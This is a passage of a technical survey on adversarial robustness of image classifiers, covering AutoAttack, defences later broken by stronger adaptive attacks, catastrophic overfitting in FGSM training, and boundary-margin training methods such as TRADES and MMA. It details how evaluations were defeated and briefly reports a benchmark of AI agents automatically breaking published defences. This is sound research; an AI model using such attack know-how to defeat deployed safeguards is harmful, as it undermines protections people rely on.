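AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein chose attacks that fail for different reasons:

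- APGD with cross-entropy is vulnerable to saturation but useful against randomised defences, where the attack must make the correct class improbable and not merely push it into second place.
- APGD with a targeted DLR loss is unaffected by the scale of the logits. It aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, so it can find a near boundary that does not belong to the runner-up. On one CIFAR-10 network, targeting lowered robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.
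- FAB, like DeepFool, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, using the gradients of the logits and not of the loss.
- Square Attack needs no gradient, so it can cross jumps and flat regions.

Their results on five CIFAR-10 networks, with budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, show why one attack is not enough:

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
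|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative training loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Level-set control | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

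In the first row, the boundary was within 8/255 of every image the network classified correctly, but APGD with cross-entropy reached it for only about 4% of the test images. Level-set control is the defence whose logits Croce and Hein rescaled. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the set of winners changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for this network, while Square Attack found the most. With more queries and restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so AutoAttack's 18.50% overestimated the network's robust accuracy. On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks gave accuracies within half a percentage point of each other.

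Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For randomised defences, they averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and left out FAB, because FAB returns points almost exactly on the boundary, where a slight random shift of the boundary can undo the attack.

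### Defences that AutoAttack overestimated

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, but some later defences, including "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", have passed it while remaining easy to fool. This defence adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions, predicts from several layers of the network, and combines the predictions with CrossMax, a rule that normalises and sorts the scores. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the defence's loss around an image and found a surface full of sharp spikes. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother. The attack from the original evaluation also passed only 60% of the cases in Zimmermann and colleagues' test.

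They then strengthened the attack step by step on 100 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, transferred | 32.6% |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% |
| The same, with a different loss and more averaging | 11.3% |

The largest gain came from attacking a copy of the network that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then transferring the adversarial examples to the real network. This attack deliberately exploits the second warning sign. The defence had looked credible partly because large perturbations made against it resembled the target class, as they often do for robust networks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients are not reliable evidence of robustness.

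Attacks need checking too. An earlier version of their report had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget, until a developer of the defence found it. They now save the altered images and measure the perturbations with a separate program.

An attack can also fail because the surface it crosses is not a decision boundary of the complete system, as happened in 2026 with dummy-class defences. These defences give a ten-class network ten extra outputs, one paired with each real class. Training steers adversarial examples of a dog towards "dummy dog", and the system reports "dog" for either output. An ordinary attack is designed to push the score for "dog" below some other score, and the easiest one to raise is "dummy dog". The image crosses the surface where these two scores tie, but the system still reports "dog".

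Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, lower both scores together, giving more weight to the higher one. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this reduced the robust accuracy of one such defence from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%. AutoAttack had usable gradients but followed them to the wrong boundary. A chart in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% instead, which is also a gap of about 30 points.

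There are many such cases. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They collected 51 implementations of defences to test whether AI agents could break them automatically. The best agent of early 2025, long since overtaken, broke 21% of them. Another agent broke 75% of a set of simplified teaching versions but only 13% of the real ones, so much of the difficulty seems to come from working with untidy research code.

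Researchers still object more to how defences are evaluated than to the theory. Zhang and colleagues argue that known ideas, applied thoroughly, are now enough to break a defence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that robustness to small bounded perturbations remains largely unsolved after a decade and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They expect language models to be harder to evaluate, because text is discrete and gradients guide the search less well. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure for gradient masking that covers deterministic, randomised and multimodal systems. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the same mistake in privacy research, where developers built defences that altered the gradients an attack follows, then tested them only with fixed attacks.

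### Loss curves and steps to failure

The course of an attack might reveal more than its final result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on three versions of a small network for Fashion-MNIST, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. One had natural training. The other two trained on an equal mix of ordinary images and 20-step PGD examples, with ε = 0.1 for one and ε = 0.2 for the other. Robust accuracy comes from 20 steps of ε/4 with three random restarts:

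| Training | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each network, Durgule also followed a single PGD run on 3,000 correctly classified test images. At ε = 0.1, the average loss rose similarly for both adversarially trained networks and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Yet their robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 differed by almost 60 points. Durgule concludes that similar loss curves do not imply similar robustness.

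The loss curves and the 60-point gap come from different budgets, which weakens the comparison. Durgule recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' accuracies differed by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are unsurprising. For at least 64% of the test images, the network trained at ε = 0.1 withstood PGD at that budget but not at 0.2. For many of these images, the boundary was therefore probably just outside the smaller box, where an attack confined to that box could not reach it.

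Durgule also measured the cosine between successive gradients. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the more robust one. We therefore cannot infer from steady gradients that the boundary is distant, or from unsteady ones that it is near.

The number of steps before the first wrong answer did follow the order of robustness. The naturally trained network mostly failed after one step, the network trained at ε = 0.1 failed after varying numbers of steps, and the one trained at 0.2 often stayed correct through all 20. But this measure is closely related to robust accuracy, since the share of images that are never misclassified during a run is the accuracy under that run. It also could have separated the two adversarially trained networks only slightly at ε = 0.1, because the accuracies in the table imply that no more than about 15% of correctly classified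 images could fail on one and 11% on the other. All the results come from one small architecture and one dataset, and Durgule did not check them with AutoAttack.

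## Networks trained on FGSM examples alone

A network trained only on FGSM examples can abruptly lose nearly all its robustness to PGD, even though FGSM rarely fools it. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Within about one pass through the training images, the network's accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7% and its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%. By then, a decision boundary lay within 8/255 of every test image the network classified correctly, but FGSM's single step usually missed it.

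### Early attempts

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to minimize the average of the loss on each original image and the loss on its FGSM version, recomputing the FGSM version as the weights changed. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

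These tests used only FGSM. The newly trained network misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM examples made on the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when they were made from its own gradients. Athalye and colleagues later listed this pattern as one sign of gradient masking, although the gap here is small.

On a two-class linear classifier, FGSM training cannot fail in this way. The attack lowers F by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so training minimises the average of

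log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − F(x)))

For a linear classifier, the loss on FGSM examples is small only where F(x) is well above ε‖w‖₁, so the boundary is farther than ε from the image. In a deep network, the gradient can change inside the box of allowed perturbations, so training can lower the loss at the one corner that FGSM picks without lowering it elsewhere in the box.

Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no robustness to PGD. They attributed this to label leaking, in which the network overfits to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces. FGSM computes each perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal the label. With a small ε, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find much the same examples as PGD.

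### A boundary that returns

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the boundary distortion that Kim, Lee and Lee had identified in 2020 in networks trained on FGSM examples alone. A network with this distortion classifies an image correctly after a full FGSM step but misclassifies it after a shorter step in the same direction.

A constructed example shows how this looks along one line. Let t be the distance moved in the FGSM direction, in units of 1/255, and suppose that the score difference is F = 2 − 0.2t in a healthy network and F = 2 − 1.5t + 0.2t² in a distorted one:

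| Distance t | F, healthy | F, distorted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

In the healthy network, the boundary on this line is 10/255 away, beyond the budget of 8/255. In the distorted network, the boundary is only 1.73/255 away, but the line crosses back into the correct class at 5.77/255. A full FGSM step therefore fails and leaves F higher than at the original image. FGSM with a budget of 4/255 succeeds. PGD with steps of 2/255 also succeeds, because it crosses the boundary on its first step and then alternates between t = 4 and t = 2, where the image is misclassified.

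Trained networks show a similar pattern. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used FGSM steps of different lengths to attack a collapsed network that had been trained with ε = 8/255. Accuracy was low at 2/255 and unexpectedly high at 6/255, which they call epsilon overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise reports that small perturbations did more damage than large ones after the collapse, and that unaltered images ended up much closer to the boundary. Its explanation is that a new boundary forms around the perturbed points, which puts them back in the correct class.

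An attack's final perturbation also shrinks when the network collapses. Wong and colleagues found that PGD moves most pixel values to the edge of their range on a healthy network, but leaves more of them in between on a collapsed one. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a similar drop in perturbation size for another multi-step attack. A two-step version of that attack could detect the collapse from this drop, even though it fooled the network only 16% of the time. Smaller perturbations do not by themselves prove that the boundary has moved closer, because an attack whose gradient signs keep reversing also ends with a small perturbation.

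### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues made FGSM training work on CIFAR-10 by starting each step from a random point in the box. They tested the networks with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts at ε = 8/255:

| Training | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
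| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

FGSM training took about 12 minutes, and PGD training took 69. To stop a run in time, the researchers attacked one small batch of training images with five steps of PGD and watched for a sudden drop in accuracy.

Exact verification, which does not rely on an attack, is possible for small MNIST networks. It proved that 96.8% of the digits had no adversarial example within 0.1 after FGSM training with random starts, compared with 96.7% after PGD training. So FGSM training can move the boundary away from the data rather than just hide it from attacks.

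Wong and colleagues thought random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network might learn to resist only changes of that size. A random start followed by a step of 16/255 also pushes every value to its limit, and training this way fails too.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD examples after setting the perturbation of every pixel value to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD examples, so variety was unnecessary as long as the attack found a good corner. They then trained with plain FGSM, without randomness and with a step of 7/255. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts. This supports their argument that random starts help mainly by shortening the perturbation.

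Random starts only raise the ε at which FGSM training fails. In their experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255. Training with random starts worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 it also ended with 0% accuracy against PGD. Training on two-step PGD examples collapsed too, at even larger ε.

### Loss of local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to the gradient, which suddenly began to vary widely within the box around an image. In their ResNet-18, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Before that, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM's single step was finding nearly the worst perturbation.

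The researchers saw how this can happen in a much smaller network, which had one convolutional layer with four filters, small patterns of weights applied across the whole image. During FGSM training with ε = 10/255, one filter turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. On ordinary images its output was mostly negative, so most of the ReLUs after it stayed off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient almost completely. Setting that one filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

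Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus this cosine to the training loss. Training with it took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. On CIFAR-10, it prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

### The collapse batch by batch

Most earlier studies measured robustness once per epoch, which is too coarse to show the order of events. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches, roughly a quarter of an epoch. Two successive checkpoints captured most of the change:

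| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The share of all images that the network classified correctly before PGD altered them but not after rose from 29% to 69%. More frequent checkpoints showed that the sharp drop in PGD accuracy took only 75 batches.

The gradients changed before PGD accuracy dropped. In further runs, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop. Teymourian and colleagues saw the same order in their run, where two measures of gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775 and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated about 50 batches later.

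Robust accuracy measured with a weak version of PGD, using three steps of 2/255, rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. Someone who monitored training with the three-step attack would have concluded that the network was becoming more robust. Pan identifies this state as gradient masking. In the constructed profile above, the first 2/255 step would have crossed the boundary, so the real loss surface must be more complicated than a single dip along the FGSM direction.

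Pan also followed 1,000 validation images individually. About 16% of those that were robust at first failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures had a median logit margin of 1.02 at the first checkpoint, compared with 1.62 for the others. The images failed in a similar order in a separately trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) found that networks trained on images with large gradients collapsed first as the step size grew. A small margin and a steep gradient both reduce the first-order estimate of the boundary distance, F/‖∇F‖₁, so the two findings may mean that images already close to the boundary lose their robustness first.

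### Weight drift and the reset

Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that hardly affects the training loss. As evidence, Pan compares the current weights with a running average of past weights, which many training programs already keep. Each batch moved this average by 0.05% of its distance from the current weights, so the 100 batches of the collapse contributed about 5% to it. The network with the averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse.

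Pan then moved the network's weights in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and made new FGSM examples at each point. On paths that ended after the collapse, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but PGD accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. If the loss is that flat, gradient descent does almost nothing to bring the weights back.

The measurements fit the flat path better than random drift. All three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which is surprisingly regular for a random process. Pan also accepts that plain FGSM training, the kind in which the flat path was measured, drifts in a consistent direction.

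The flatness may also depend on the training settings. In the run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy on FGSM examples doubled during the collapse, which would normally lower the training loss considerably. Pan used label smoothing, which in its usual form would set the target probability of the correct class to 64% here instead of 100%. With ten classes, the loss then cannot fall below about 1.44, while a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. Because this range is narrow, even a large improvement changes the loss by only a small percentage.

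The proposed remedy replaces the weights with their running average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. In healthy runs, this accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first epoch of a collapse it fell at least 9.6 points below. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the collapse had already affected the average, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

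Plain FGSM training reached only 38.34% with the reset, about the same as selecting the best averaged network. Pan therefore combined the reset with a training loss that also penalises differences between the logits of original and perturbed images. With this loss, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed when the reset was left out. None of the four runs that used the reset collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%.

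But the reset was active in only one of those four runs, so it cannot explain why the other collapse disappeared. Pan notes that adding measurements to the program changes which runs collapse, and that four successes are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. A control experiment provides better evidence. In it, a single reset at a fixed epoch rescued a run that otherwise collapsed and brought it to 49.99%.

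### The perturbation as a trigger

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. Zhao and colleagues argue that an FGSM perturbation acts as a weak trigger for the correct class, and that a separate pathway in the network learns to recognise it. This develops the older idea of label leaking.

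Their main evidence is an experiment with ε = 16/255 in which they added a term to discourage perturbations from resembling the average perturbation for their class. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training with random starts normally ended with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the added term, it didn't collapse and ended at 14.76%.

Other results fit this explanation less well. One collapsed CIFAR-100 network correctly classified 39.4% of unaltered images, 47.4% of FGSM examples, and 52.4% of images with only random noise added. Random noise carries no information about the class, so the higher accuracy on FGSM examples need not come from class information in the perturbations. The perturbations for different classes were also clearly distinct before the collapse but overlapped almost completely afterwards. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation.

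They also found that collapsed networks contain weights far from their layer's average. Penalising these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs and gave 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. By contrast, Pan found that the change was spread through the network. Restoring the fifth of the weight arrays that accounted for most of the change raised PGD accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. Both observations could be correct, since the budgets differ by a factor of two. However, outlying weights may be a symptom of the collapse and not its whole mechanism.

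Zhao and colleagues also report that GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at 16/255, a budget at which Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found it stable. Differences in training settings might explain the different results. Either way, the penalty does not guarantee that the gradient stays aligned.

### Choosing the step from the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues treat the fixed step length as the main problem. Their method, SORA, compares the slope of the loss at the start of the step with the slope at its end. Training already computes most of what this requires, so the comparison costs almost nothing. If v is the second slope divided by the first and α₀ is the distance between the two points, the slope should reach zero at about

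α₀ / (1 − v)

which is where the loss peaks if the slope changes at a constant rate. When the loss is nearly linear, v is close to 1 and the formula gives a very long step, so SORA sets a maximum. When the slope reverses, v is negative and the step becomes shorter.

In the distorted profile, the slope of F is −1.5 at the image and +1.7 after a full step of 8/255. This makes v about −1.13, so the rule estimates a step of 3.75/255, which is where F is lowest. SORA applies the rule to the loss, which is not exactly quadratic, and averages v over many images. It then draws a separate step length for each pixel value, between zero and the estimate, so that training also covers points inside the box. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented the collapse on a range of datasets and networks without adjustments to its settings.

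### The FastAT benchmark

Because published remedies use different networks and training schedules, their results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods under the same conditions, with three runs each and no extra data. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with ε = 8/255:

| Training method | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Minutes |
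|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% | 33 |
| Random start | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09% | 32 |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 35 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 43 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 49 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 117 |

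N-FGSM adds noise from a range wider than the budget, LIET removes information about the label during training, and NuAT penalises inconsistent outputs. Plain FGSM scores above 0% because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on validation images, which normally comes before any collapse.

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. This holds against PGD without averaged weights, but the single-step methods all used averaging. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods do slightly worse than PGD with averaged weights, but take less than half the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, LIET does marginally better, with 19.88% against 19.77%.

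SSAT, the method of Kim, Lee and Lee, adjusts the length of the step to counter boundary distortion. It did well against PGD, but AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by a further 13 points, compared with fewer than 4 for PGD training with averaged weights. For at least 13% of the test images, 50 steps of PGD had therefore failed to find a boundary that was within 8/255 of the image.

Some remedies also depend heavily on the dataset or on chance. NuAT had the best single-step result in the benchmark on CIFAR-10 but scored only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where LIET reached 26.64%. ELLE, which encourages the loss to stay locally linear, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points across runs.

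## Training that moves the boundary away from the data

If an input's distance from the boundary limits what an attacker can do, training that moves the boundary away from the data should make attacks fail more often. Mądry and colleagues tested this with adversarial training. For each batch of training images, PGD approximates the inner maximisation of their min-max problem, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The attack has to run again for each batch because changing the weights also moves the boundary.

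After natural training, a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of test images correctly without an attack, but only 3.5% under 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255. After adversarial training, the same design classified 87.3% correctly without an attack and 45.8% under PGD. The prediction is therefore broadly correct, but the boundary is still too close to about half of the images, and accuracy without an attack is lower.

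### The gradient at the worst perturbation

The outer problem is to lower φ(θ), the highest loss within the box. The perturbation that attains this loss changes with the weights, so it isn't obvious that training can hold it fixed while computing a gradient. Danskin's theorem justifies doing so. If the loss is continuously differentiable in θ and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

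∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

For a tiny change in the weights, φ and the loss at δ* change by the same amount to first order. A training step can therefore treat the adversarial example as an ordinary image.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. Their ReLUs have kinks, though Mądry and colleagues expect training almost never to land exactly on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires a truly optimal perturbation. If the perturbation is suboptimal, the computed gradient can be zero, which stops training. PGD can guarantee at most a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the highest point of some smaller region, so the step still lowers the worst loss in that region.

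Training can also fail to lower the worst-case loss φ when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, although Mądry and colleagues concluded that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers it. Suppose two perturbations tie, and their loss gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). A small step of length η against the first gradient lowers the first loss by η but raises the second by 2η, so φ rises. A small step in the direction (−1, −3) lowers both losses.

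*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) warns of this failure and describes a 2023 algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction, that combines the gradients from several adversarial examples. In the example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the combined gradient (0.1, 0.3), and the resulting step lowers both losses. Near-ties may be common, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima of similar height in 100,000 PGD runs. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in their training runs, so the simple gradient seems to work well enough in practice.

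### Capacity

A straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the boxes of half-width ε around them. Separating the boxes can require a much more complicated boundary, and so a larger network. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST, starting with a tiny convolutional network and repeatedly doubling its size. Even the small networks became accurate when trained on unmodified images, but after PGD training they gave the same answer for every digit.

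On CIFAR-10, they compared a simple ResNet with one whose layers were ten times wider:

| Network | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Natural | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Natural | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised accuracy on unaltered images by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1. Here, the added capacity mostly reduced the loss of accuracy on unaltered images that comes with training for robustness.

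The first layer of the robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so it did little more than compare each pixel with three thresholds. A change to a pixel far below a threshold has no effect on the output. Mądry and colleagues tried to build such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image.

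### Natural error and boundary error

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) splits the robust error, the share of inputs on which an ideal attacker would succeed, into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share that the network classifies correctly but that lies within ε of the decision boundary.

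The adversarially trained wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.7%. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD is 45.8%, so its boundary error is at least 87.3 − 45.8 = 41.5 points. The naturally trained version has a natural error of 4.8% and a boundary error of at least 91.7 points. Adversarial training thus raised the natural error by 7.9 points and lowered the boundary error found with PGD by about 50 points. Under AutoAttack, their public network has an accuracy of 44.04%, which gives a slightly higher lower bound of 43.1 points for the boundary error.

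The training method of Zhang and colleagues, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{x′} L(f(x), f(x′))

where x′ ranges over the allowed perturbed images. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second compares the network's output on the perturbed image with its output on the original, without using the correct label.

The two-class version shows why the second term limits boundary error. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The second term applies a decreasing loss to f(x)f(x′)/λ. If the boundary is within ε of x, some allowed x′ makes this product zero or negative, and the loss is then at least 1. The average of the second term is therefore at least the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues prove that no tighter bound of this type holds for every classifier and every data distribution.

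Training approximates the inner maximum with PGD. The attack starts from the original image plus a little random noise, because at the original image itself the outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

The setting 1/λ controls how much weight the second term receives. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, where the boundary error is the gap between the two accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured, with and without 20-step PGD:

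| 1/λ | Natural error | Boundary error, at least | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.69% | 64.78% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 12.09% | 46.41% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 12.99% | 42.33% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 16.18% | 34.15% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 18.28% | 31.08% | 50.64% |

As the setting increases, each additional point of natural error brings a smaller reduction in boundary error, from 5.4 points between settings of 0.1 and 0.4 to only 1.5 points between 3 and 5.

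On a larger network, TRADES reached 84.92% accuracy without an attack and 56.61% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. A later evaluation with many PGD restarts and transferred examples lowered the TRADES figure to 52.92%, so the improvement was smaller than first measured.

### A separate budget for each image

PGD training uses the same ε for every image, however close the boundary is. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) shows that training with a fixed ε can move the boundary closer to an image even while the worst-case loss falls.

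Let t be the distance moved along one attack direction, in units of 1/255, and suppose the score difference is F = 1 − 0.5t. The boundary is at t = 2, and with a budget of 8 the attacker can lower F to −3. After a training step, suppose F = 1 − 0.8t + 0.06t². The lowest value within the budget is about −1.67, so the worst-case loss has fallen, but the boundary has moved closer to the data point, from t = 2 to about t = 1.4.

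Ding and colleagues prove that what a successful training step guarantees depends on how ε compares with the distance to the boundary. If ε is smaller than that distance, the step raises a lower bound on it. If ε equals the distance, the step cannot reduce it. If ε is larger, the step raises only an upper bound, so the distance may not increase. Their proof covers training on the logit margin, and they extend part of it to cross-entropy.

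Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training therefore uses each image's own boundary distance d(x) as its budget. For correctly classified images, it minimises

max(0, d_max − d(x))

so it pushes the boundary away until the distance reaches d_max. For misclassified images, it uses the ordinary loss. Under some smoothness conditions, the gradient of d(x) with respect to the weights is proportional to the gradient of the logit margin at the nearest boundary point. Raising the correct class's lead at that point thus moves the boundary away from the image.

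The algorithm finds this point by running PGD and then searching along the line between the original and perturbed images for where the model's answer changes. It stores the point's distance from the original image as that image's starting budget in the next round. The search only approximates the nearest point. When Ding and colleagues trained only on boundary points, the loss surface became so flat that these points were hard to find with PGD, so they added the loss on unaltered images with a weight of one third.

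They then measured the distances for 500 CIFAR-10 training images under an ℓ2 budget. After PGD training with ε = 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, while some were farther away than 2.5. After MMA training, 20.4% were within 0.05. These are their ℓ∞ results, together with those for the released TRADES network:

| Training | No attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
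| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| PGD, ε = 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| PGD, ε rising from 0 to 24/255 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

PGD training with a budget of 24/255 fails almost completely, but works if the budget starts at zero and grows. We would expect this from the theorem, because a small early budget is less likely to exceed the boundary distance. MMA training loses little accuracy when d_max is high, but at 8/255 it is hardly better than ordinary PGD training. Increasing an image's boundary distance from 12/255 to 20/255 counts as much towards the MMA objective as increasing it from 4/255 to 12/255, but only the second change affects robust accuracy at 8/255.

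Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, also try to increase the average distance between the data and the decision boundary. They report that ordinary training increases the smallest distance but lowers the average, and that a penalty designed to raise the average improves robustness.

### A boundary that moves both ways

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, calculated how fast the boundary moves relative to each image during training. If x̂ is the boundary point nearest to an image and θ′ is the rate at which the weights change, the speed is

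s = ∇_θF(x̂) · θ′ / ‖∇_xF(x̂)‖_q

The numerator is the rate at which the weight change raises the score difference F at the boundary point. Dividing by the slope with respect to the input converts this into a distance. If one update raises F by 0.02 at a point where the absolute slopes add up to 10, the boundary moves away by about 0.002, or half a grey level.

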